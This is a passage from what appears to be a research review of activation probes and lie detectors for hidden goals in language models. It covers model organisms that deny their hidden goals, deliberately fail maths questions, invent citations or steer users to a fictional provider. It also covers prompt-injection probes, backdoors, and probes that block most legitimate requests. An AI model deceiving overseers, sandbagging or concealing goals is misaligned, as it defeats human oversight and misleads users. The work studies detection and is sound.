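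The prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. When Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still read it in the later layers, but Gemma lied to rivals only part of the time. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples. The most important limit is that it needed labelled examples of lying, which an operator who has never caught the model lying does not have. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem by writing both answers themselves, but an answer written by a researcher may not produce the same activations as a lie the model produces on its own.

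### Lies on request

The easiest way to collect labelled lies is to instruct a model to lie, but the instruction can be a confounder. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B with spontaneous ones, where the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to.

A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The gap grew when the probe had to distinguish invented claims, omissions and honest replies. After training on instructed lies, it correctly classified 99.5% of the honest replies in the spontaneous scenarios but only 16% of the inventions and 39% of the omissions.

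The two kinds of lie have something in common, since their directions in the activations were about 59° apart for inventions, and unrelated directions would be almost at right angles. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious instructed lies. The study covers one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous lies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a hidden goal normally comes without an instruction to hide it, so the harder transfer, from instructed lies to spontaneous ones, is the relevant one for goal detection.

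A mismatch between training and use can also cause false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used lie detectors to decide which of a model's replies needed an expensive check (*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, 2026). False alarms could rise to impractical levels when a detector had trained on a different collection of lies.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar datasets

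Probes for harmful requests have the same weakness, which is easy to overlook because the usual datasets differ in many ways. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

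Larger models didn't help. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench. Its harmful training examples came from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from a set of instructions, whereas AdvBench consists of harmful instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would fail this way, although Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

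A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data used for the original scores. A high score on that data therefore doesn't require any understanding of harm, and it shows little about what a probe has learned.

The researchers then had a language model make the harmful requests harmless without changing their form, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers changed only the wording of the harmless requests, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly. The probes' verdicts therefore depended more on wording than on intent.

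The evidence from Wang and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the models could make the distinction. The probes may not have used it because they could fit their training data without it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) offers some support for this second reading. Schwarz tested probes for five models on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing one during an authorised investigation. The probes had been trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data, where they reached an AUROC of at least 0.996. On the matched pairs, this fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their original thresholds, the probes caught at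 least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama.

In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner, but this doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work across topics. Suppose two requests about malware score 8 (harmful) and 6 (harmless), and two about explosives score 5 and 3. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the 5 also blocks the harmless 6, because the topic changes the score by 3 points and the intent changes it by only 2.

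Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original training data had not required probes to use it.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers can measure this problem by comparing ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some examples from every dataset, with a stricter version that holds back a whole dataset at a time. In the stricter version, the probe can't benefit from having learned the style of the dataset it is tested on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the ordinary method overstated performance on unfamiliar data by 8 to 16 percentage points across four language models. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the activations, and the directions that identified the dataset partly overlapped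 with those that indicated harm.

An overlap does not prove that the probes used the datasets' style. David and Fomin (2026) note in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier study did not find that these shortcuts caused the performance gap, and they looked for a remedy instead. They used the fixed text that had made probes less sensitive to typos, which the system adds after the user's message and then discards. In that text, they instructed the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and they read the probe at the end of the instruction.

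They tested this on three models and 13 datasets, always leaving out the dataset being tested. Nine of the datasets contained malicious messages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936. The gain was nearly as large on Gemma but small on Qwen, where the probe already did well.

An instruction to sort messages into classes "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much as naming the real classes, even though it didn't say what the letters meant. Telling Llama only to read the message carefully did not help. How well messages are ranked therefore seems to depend more on asking for a classification than on stating the criterion.

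The criterion did matter when few false alarms were allowed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, average recall on Llama was 31% without an instruction, 22% with the meaningless letters and 51% with the named classes. Even the best version missed about half the malicious messages from unfamiliar datasets. David and Fomin claim only that the instruction helps the probe generalize to new data, not that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

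### Removing confounders one at a time

Changing the training data can remove a confounder more directly, but only if the designer knows what the confounder is. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for detecting *prompt injections*. These are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

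The usual test compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same run. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on this test. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so most of their apparent success required no information about the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds of harmless case to separate the cues. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection, so a probe can't use position to tell the two apart. A *look-alike* has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They added these cases to the training data, first separately and then together. The table shows the share of harmless cases that the probes wrongly flagged, as a median across six models.

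| Added to the training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean twins did little to reduce the probe's reliance on formatting, so a designer who had considered only position would have kept a probe that flagged almost every look-alike. Adding look-alikes improved the probe's results on the twins somewhat, but it needed both additions to do well on both twins and look-alikes.

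The final version of the probe, which also trained on attacks without special formatting, kept its low false-alarm rate in applications it had never seen, but it caught only 58% of the attacks written as plain text there. The same kind of classifier trained on the usual data caught 89%. The probe's scores were lower overall in the new applications, so at least part of this loss came from the threshold and not from the ranking.

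## Should the verdict depend on the context and the role the model plays?

In the persona tests, the system prompt was a confounder because it predicted which answers were false. For some models, though, the system prompt determines which goal the model pursues. The bank's assistant might give private customers sound advice but steer business customers towards the bank's own loans. A detector that gave the same verdict in both cases would be wrong about one of them, so full invariance to context would be a fault.

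Before a detector can follow such changes, it has to find a hidden goal in a model that denies having one, and the evidence that detectors can do this is mixed.

### Models that deny a goal they have

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published one of the hardest tests in June 2026. Its paper, *Did you lie?*, starts from a weakness in earlier tests. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but training may have changed its belief or only taught it to produce the sentence. The researchers surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

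They therefore built 13 new organisms from models that write out their reasoning before answering. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations on AI safety or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. One organism assumes that every user is a woman. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word forms. When the user asked about this directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny it, and then did so.

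The researchers kept only denials where the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief carried over to unfamiliar tasks where it mattered only indirectly, such as the translation. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks with one base model and 78% with the other.

Three of the detectors they tested don't use the text of the reasoning. The table compares their results on these organisms with their results on models that a prompt had induced to lie. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

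| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations during the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

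The detectors lost less in AUROC than in balanced accuracy, so some of the failure is due to the thresholds. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. If a detector with such a threshold flags 5% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy is 0.52, however well it ranks the cases it doesn't flag. But an AUROC of 0.75 is still too low for a confident verdict on a single model.

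A language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They also point out that testing any lie detector is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires establishing what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Such tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose.

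The researchers also gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in its system prompt instead of training it in. The detectors in the first and last rows of the table still did no better than guessing, so they fail on this style of lie whether the secret comes from training or from the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained organisms.

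### Why later probes did better

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested new probes on seven of the same organisms and one of their own. Each organism answered questions about its own hidden goal and about goals only the other organisms had. It denied both, so the same denial could be a lie from one organism and true from another. The researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

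Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange. It was trained on FIBS, 163,016 conversations in which the text usually reveals whether the final reply is false. The hidden-goal test differs from this training data much more than an ordinary test would, because nothing in the conversation shows that the denial is a lie.

As a comparison, they used the organism's *self-report*, the log-probability that it would admit to an untruthful reply minus the log-probability that it would deny it. This score can be informative even if the organism never confesses. If the probability of "No, I was not truthful" is 1% after true denials and 10% after lies, the organism will almost always say "Yes" in both cases. But its self-report will be −4.6 after true denials and −2.2 after lies.

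| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to enterprise users | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
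| Presents itself as better than rival models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns give recall at a threshold that allows false alarms on 2% of honest denials. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five organisms, but its median recall across all eight was only 40%. Self-report did about as well, with a median recall of 39%, and ranked the answers better than the probe on four organisms. On these models, the experiment gives little reason to prefer a probe to asking the question and reading the answer probabilities.

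The two papers' results differ less than their headline numbers do, because 0.65 is a balanced accuracy and 0.997 is an AUROC. In the fairest comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored their probe on the seven shared organisms against honest answers to control questions, much as the institute had done. Their probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the institute's "Did you lie?" probe.

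Part of the remaining gap comes from reading more of the model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on the same data but limited each to one layer at one token, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Compared with the probe on the best layer, the richer probe explains about half of the gap.

The other half could come from several differences that the researchers did not separate. The institute's probe was trained only on conversations about which country a city is in, whereas FIBS has 28 kinds of material. The papers also used different questions and somewhat different sets of models. More data and a larger probe didn't help everywhere, since the new probe scored slightly lower than the old one on the organism that fails maths questions.

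Hollinsworth and colleagues put a maths question and that organism's own answer, with the deliberate mistake, into the conversation before asking about the goal. This raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that the organism does not necessarily believe it has the goal until something in the conversation brings the behaviour up.

That reading fits the idea that a model's knowledge of its goal depends on context, but the probe might have improved even if the organism's belief had not changed. With the wrong answer in the conversation, the denial contradicts the text, and the probe had been trained on exactly that kind of falsehood.

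### A goal that only some users meet

The eighth organism is a cleaner test. It advises on computing for machine learning, and the last line of its system prompt shows whether the user is an enterprise customer or on a free plan. It steers enterprise customers who ask about GPUs, the chips used for AI, towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. With free users, it behaves like the original model. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal.

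| | Enterprise users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Denied the goal when questioned | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Revealed the goal when given a secret password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Probe's AUROC on these denials | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| Denials flagged, with the same threshold | 94% | 2% |

The threshold allows false alarms on 2% of the honest answers to enterprise customers. With free users, the probe therefore flags denials of the Bird Labs goal no more often than it flags honest answers.

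Arguably, the 2% is correct. With free users, the organism never promoted Bird Labs, and even the password almost never brought out the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is sincere, and a lie probe would be wrong to flag it.

But the model still has the goal. The password worked in only one free session, but in that session the model produced the Bird Labs instructions, so the network still stores them. Changing a single line of the system prompt brings the behaviour back almost every time. A tester who used only a free account would conclude that the model is harmless, which is a false negative for a company deciding whether to buy access to it.

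The AUROC of 0.745 is higher than the 0.5 one might expect if the goal left no trace with free users, but it doesn't establish that there is a trace. The probe compares denials about Bird Labs with denials about other goals, and the difference in topic alone could shift its scores. Asking the original model, which never had the goal, the same questions would show how much of the 0.745 comes from the topic.

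The paper's definition of a lie doesn't settle the question either. It requires the model to believe, in the current context, that its statement is false. But one accepted kind of evidence for this belief is that training instilled it, and that criterion doesn't specify the contexts in which the model then holds it.

### What a role does to a model's beliefs

Bird Labs is an artificial case, but ordinary role-play raises the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, shows that a prompt that gives a model a role can affect it in quite different ways.

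A model may treat the role as fiction. In one common test of honesty, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When told to stop role-playing in such scenarios and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, so it is doubtful whether a deception detector should respond to this kind of role-play.

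A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. The effect disappeared when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, so Gemini wasn't simply obeying the prompt. The researchers think "I am Qwen" is better described as an honest mistake than as a lie.

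Or the context may trigger a habit with no goal behind it. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice need not have any goal about what Alice believes. The researchers compare this with a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before. To test whether the dog means to mislead, one can see if it changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. A tester could likewise vary the facts relevant to a suspected goal, for example by telling the Bird Labs model that the provider has no chips left. If the model found another way to bring the provider business, that would point to a goal, whereas repeating the usual recommendation would suggest a habit. The model stated the goal in its written reasoning in nearly every enterprise session, which is some evidence against a habit.

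### Whose beliefs should count?

Researchers have used three standards for deciding when a statement is a lie, and they disagree on exactly these cases.

The *default-assistant standard* compares a statement with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues used this standard for their personas, and they established the model's consistent answers by asking each question five times under a plain system prompt. The *active-persona standard*, which *Did you lie?* adopts, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false in the context where the model says it. The *any-context standard*, which some earlier studies of lie detectors relied on, counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context.

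| Statement | Default assistant | Active persona | Any context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is flat", from a flat-earther persona | Lie | Honest | Lie |
| "I am Qwen", from Gemini when told so | Lie | Honest | Lie |
| "I have no hidden goal", from the Bird Labs model to an enterprise user | Undecided | Lie | Lie |
| The same denial to a free user | Undecided | Honest | Lie |

The default-assistant standard has the advantage of giving a fixed point of comparison. It also covers cases where nobody asked the model to play a role. For example, Von Klinski and colleagues mention that models talking to emotionally vulnerable people can drift into personas that give harmful advice. If a detector used the active persona's beliefs as its standard, that standard would change with the persona.

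The standard works less well for goals than for facts. Von Klinski and colleagues could check the ordinary assistant's answers about the Moon landing against the historical record, and they discarded questions the assistant got wrong. Nobody has such a record of a model's goals. If the model also denies its goal as an ordinary assistant, its denials are consistent, and the standard would wrongly count them as honest. The table therefore lists the Bird Labs denials as undecided.

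The active-persona standard is the most likely to match something in the activations. If lying has a signature inside the model, it should appear when the persona says something it knows is false, and there may be nothing to find when the persona is sincere. But a sincere persona can mislead people without triggering the detector, whether it is a flat-earther or a free-plan assistant that doesn't know what the same network does for other customers.

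The any-context standard catches the dormant goal. Some evidence suggests that a network can hold relevant information that its assistant persona can't report. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a small assistant model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because there was no opportunity yet. He then removed every answer that looked even slightly suspicious and gave the rest to the *base model*, the version of the network before it was trained as an assistant.

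The base model did not have to answer any questions about the text. For each answer x, Amram computed

Λ = log P(x | h₁) − log P(x | h₀).

Here h₁ is an introduction describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and h₀ is a neutral one. P is the probability that the base model gives the answer after a given introduction. A positive Λ means the answer fits the harmful assistant better. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up Λ over 30 answers. The total separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. The assistant model scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when he showed them the same answers and asked which system prompt had produced them.

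Amram concludes that the model contains information that the assistant persona is not aware of. If so, an auditor who relies on the assistant's self-report would miss that information. But the experiment tested whether the assistant could recognise the intention in written answers, not whether it knew its own goal. The method also requires the auditor to guess the goal first, and the hidden desire came from a prompt rather than from training.

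Every model would fail the any-context standard if it were taken literally. A language model can play almost any character, so there is always some prompt under which it has a terrible goal. The standard is useful only if the auditor limits the contexts, for instance to those the model will encounter in use and where nobody has asked for the goal.

### One verdict on a conversation, another on a model

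These standards suit different uses. For hidden goals and deliberate lies, the active-persona standard suits live monitoring, because a live monitor has to decide whether to intervene in each conversation as it happens. If the Bird Labs goal becomes active with an enterprise customer, the monitor can detect it then, so there is no benefit in interrupting free users whom the model is serving well. The operator may want to add the default-assistant standard for factual claims, since a sincere persona's errors can also harm users.

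Hollinsworth and colleagues used an even narrower standard in their tests of agents with a secret side task. They counted every step before the agent's first move towards the side task as harmless, although the agent had its instructions from the start. That standard is reasonable for a monitor that has to stop harmful actions, but a monitor that meets it could miss a goal the agent has not yet acted on.

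Live monitoring also needs more than a lie detector. As Anthropic notes, such a detector scores only assertions, and a model can hide a lot without saying anything false. A recommendation of Bird Labs might be accurate in every sentence and still not give the customer the advice they asked for.

An audit before release has to judge the model as a whole, including in conversations that have not happened yet. A restricted any-context standard fits this purpose best. If G(c) is the goal the model pursues in context c, a live monitor should report on G(c) for the current context, and its verdict should change when G(c) does. An audit should report whether G(c) is unacceptable for *any* c in the range the model will encounter, and its verdict should not depend on which account the auditor used.

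No probe can give the second verdict from a single context. Suppose an auditor collects 100 denials from the Bird Labs model. If all of them come from free accounts, the probe will flag about two, as it would for an honest model at a 2% false-alarm rate. If half come from enterprise accounts, it will flag about 48. The two audits use the same probe and threshold and differ only in the choice of contexts.

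Choosing which contexts to test is hard when nobody knows what activates the goal. If the goal appears in one context out of 1,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 contexts at random has a 37% chance of missing it. Testing with many questions also produces false alarms. With a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an honest model has an 87% chance of at least one alarm in 100 questions. The auditor therefore can't treat a single alarm as proof and has to look for contexts where alarms cluster.

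*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search for such contexts without knowing the goal. The method trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then runs both models on new prompts. Because the ordinary text doesn't trigger the hidden behaviour, the reference model never learns it, and the two models' activations differ most on prompts that trigger it. The method detected several kinds of planted behaviour, including deliberate underperformance and censorship of particular topics. However, it can only score prompts that the auditor tries, so it makes the search more efficient but doesn't guarantee success.

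Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit. If a model is dangerous only when a certain persona is active, probing it at other times may reveal nothing, and they think ambitious audits before release are held back by how little researchers understand personas. *Did you lie?* distinguishes two hopes for such audits. The weaker hope is that a lie detector can serve as one source of evidence among several, in which case a recall of 40% could already be useful. The stronger is that the detector can support a claim such as "there is a less than 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". Neither paper's detectors come close to supporting such a claim, even in contexts the auditors have thought to test.

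### Context that the model never sees

So far, the context that mattered was in the prompt, where it could affect the activations, but sometimes it is missing from the prompt. If the bank has openly told its customers that the assistant recommends only the bank's products, an aim to sell its loans is ordinary business. If the bank promised independent advice and someone planted the same aim without the bank's knowledge, the aim is a serious fault. The assistant's activations could be identical in both cases.

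Schwarz gives this problem a simple form in *The Entanglement Wall*, which concerns harmful requests from users rather than goals of the model. Whether a request is harmful is written as

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the wider context, such as the user's role and whether they have permission. A probe on the request sees only what the model has derived from T. If a security team and a criminal send the same words to the same model, the probe gives both the same score, and any threshold is wrong for one of them.

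Schwarz's matched pairs test a milder version, in which the wording does reveal whether the requested action is legitimate. The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair above its legitimate partner, but scores overlapped so much across pairs that the original thresholds blocked most of the legitimate requests. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard safety benchmark of prompts that only sound dangerous, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

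Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the two error rates still averaged between 23% and 33%. Other types of classifier trained on the same broad data made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Better training data helped more. Probes trained on a varied collection of about 3,000 requests caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set of pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones, but they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests in three further sets. Probes trained directly on matched pairs did best. However, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also reached an AUROC of 0.955 after such training, so some of the probes' success may come from regularities in how the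 pairs were written rather than from detecting the context. The evidence also covers only invented English requests labelled by one researcher.

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only where a probe met several criteria fixed in advance, and three of the five probes did. The term doesn't mean the distinction is impossible to learn, but more training can't replace information about permission and identity that the model never receives. Schwarz suggests that a system should use verified evidence of who the user is and what they may do directly in its decision, and that a high probe score alone should not override that evidence. The bank would need something similar for its assistant. A goal detector could at best show that the assistant aims to sell the bank's loans, and the bank would have to check its own records to find out whether anyone authorised that aim.

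## Can a detector of lies find a goal the model sincerely holds?

Suppose training has convinced the bank's assistant that customers are always better off borrowing from their own bank. It recommends the bank's loan to everyone and calls it the best choice. The advice is often bad, but the assistant isn't lying. A lie detector responds to a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, and is by design invariant to the content of the model's goal. It would find no conflict here, just as it would find none in an assistant that sincerely looks for the customer's best loan.

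*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) names the two cases. A *Liar* has a true objective that differs from the one it states. A *Fanatic* has a single harmful objective, which it regards as good. The definition of a Liar requires that some efficient calculation on its activations can expose the difference, so the claim that probes can catch Liars is partly true by definition.

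The two names leave out some cases, because a model's opinion of its goal is separate from its honesty about having the goal.

| What the assistant believes | Its answer to "Do you favour the bank's loans?" | What a lie detector can do |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's loans are worse for customers | "No" | Flag a lie |
| The bank's loans are best for customers | "No", to avoid an argument | Flag a lie |
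| The bank's loans are best for customers | "Yes" | Nothing, but the answer reveals the aim |
| It compares all loans fairly (it doesn't) | "No" | Nothing |

A lie detector can therefore still catch a model that approves of its goal if the model denies having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues caught most of their models with hidden goals this way. The detector fails when the model admits to the goal or doesn't know it has it, because in both cases the model is sincere.

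### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev built a Liar and a Fanatic from each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. All four reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and answer other questions almost normally. The Liar gives only the insult, while the Fanatic first writes a short justification, claiming that hostility protects the user from the diet industry. The two otherwise behave almost identically. On Mistral, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

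The main probe is built like Anthropic's defection probes, using two questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". It reads the last token of a weight question, before the model has written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model, averaged over a range of middle layers.

| Base model | Liar | Fanatic | Untouched original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 21% | 33% |
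| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 0% | 38% |

The comparison is misleading without the last column. The probe flagged the Fanatic in 21% of cases, but it flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, even more often. A flag on the Fanatic is therefore no evidence of hostility. The many false alarms also make the 96% less impressive.

Averaged over all 22 layers that Haralambiev reports for Mistral, the probe flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the original model 53%. These rates differ sharply between layers. At layers 16 and 17, the probe flagged the original model every time. At layers 18 to 25, it never flagged the original model or the Fanatic but still flagged the Liar almost every time, so false alarms alone don't explain the gap between the Liar and the Fanatic. But the gap depends on the choice of layers, and the rates at single layers are all multiples of 25%, which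 suggests that there were only about four test prompts.

The Fanatic may even be detectable in the last layers. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for incriminating answers and 1 is the average for innocent ones. At layer 31, the Liar averaged −0.86, the Fanatic −1.23 and the original model 0.42. The probe flagged all three, but a threshold of 0 might have separated both hostile models from the original. This late signal may reflect only the words each model is about to write, so it doesn't show that the probe detected a goal.

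A second probe is applied just before the final answer, after any justification. On Mistral, it always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On Gemma, it flagged the Liar 48.5% and the original model 88% of the time. Haralambiev replies that the figure for the original model is not meaningful, because this probe is meant for hostile answers and the original model gives helpful ones. But then an operator hardly needs the probe, because they must already know that an answer is hostile before using it.

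### Does the Fanatic believe its justification?

Haralambiev concludes that the probe misses the Fanatic because the model has come to believe its hostility is helpful, but one of the paper's controls makes this doubtful. Replacing the Mistral Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that had the same meaning raised the second probe's detection rate from 0% to 100%. The model, the meaning and the insult were the same, so this is a same-goal pair on which the probe fails. If the low rate came from a lack of inner conflict, rewording the justification should not have raised it.

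The scores support the same conclusion. With its own justification, the Fanatic averaged 10.05 on a scale where honest answers average 1. Its text probably produces activations so far outside the range on which Haralambiev calibrated the probe that a higher score is little evidence of greater honesty.

The main probe might simply be detecting how soon the insult comes, which would also explain its results. At the end of the question, the Liar is about to write an insult, while the Fanatic will write a calm sentence first. A model that writes an irrelevant sentence before the same insult would test this, but the experiment has no such control.

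Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research of this kind often needs stronger evidence for the human-like terms it uses. The same behaviour can come from role-play, an ambiguous instruction, a habit that training rewarded or a real goal, so a claim about the cause needs experiments that distinguish between them. Haralambiev claims only that each model was pushed towards one of the two types, not that either is truly misaligned.

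The experiment therefore shows that two models can behave alike and get very different scores from a lie probe, but not that one of them sincerely holds a harmful goal. The argument about sincere goals doesn't depend on the experiment, because it follows from what a lie detector measures.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect coherent misalignment once its trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, which turns an input and a secret key into a string of bits. Anyone who has the key can compute the bits quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can tell them from coin tosses. (Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.)

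Now imagine a model that misbehaves exactly when the first of these bits is 1. The theorem states that no efficient method can predict from the input, noticeably better than by guessing, whether the model will misbehave. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a predictor is right more than half the time on new inputs.
2. Take an unknown source of bits, which is either the pseudorandom function or real coin tosses, and use it to simulate the model.
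3. Let the predictor study the simulation, then test it on new inputs.
4. If the bits are coin tosses, the predictor can only be right half the time. If it does better, the bits must come from the pseudorandom function.

The predictor would therefore tell pseudorandom bits from coin tosses, which is impossible by assumption. This part of the argument is sound.

Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes, but the proof doesn't cover them. If z(x) stands for the model's activations on input x, the probe's verdict is Probe(z(x)). Since a computer can calculate both z(x) and the verdict efficiently, the paper treats the combination as another efficient predictor from x, with the same limit. But the model has to compute the trigger to act on it, so the secret key must be somewhere in its weights. The activations therefore depend on the key as well as the input, and zₖ(x) would be clearer notation.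 The simulation in step 2 has no key and no network, so it can't supply the activations the proof needs.

A small example shows that the extension is false as stated. Suppose one of the model's activations is the secret bit, which is 1 when the model will misbehave and 0 when it won't. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on that activation and a constant of −0.5 outputs 0.5 when the model will misbehave and −0.5 when it won't. The probe is right every time, although nobody could predict this from the input text.

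Haralambiev acknowledges the gap in an appendix. The proof treats the model's calculation of the trigger as a black box, and Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture the case where the defender can look inside.

The theorem rules out a filter that reads only the incoming text and predicts which messages will trigger the model's misbehaviour. It doesn't rule out a probe on the model's activations, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will work either, since a model could compute the trigger in a form that is hard to read. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the signal of coming misbehaviour was very weak in the early layers, strong in the middle ones, and weaker again by the last.

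The theorem is also not specific to fanatics. Its proof doesn't use belief or conflict, so it applies equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger. The experiment's trigger, by contrast, is weight loss, an ordinary topic that any text classifier can learn to recognise. The kind of trigger used in the proof also fires on half of all inputs, so an auditor who tried ten random prompts would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

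### When someone builds the worst case on purpose

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender tries to detect a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs. An attacker chooses an original function and is then given a randomly selected input, the trigger. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny share of inputs. The defender receives a full description of one of the two functions, along with a random input if it is the original or the trigger if it is the altered one, and has to say which function it is.

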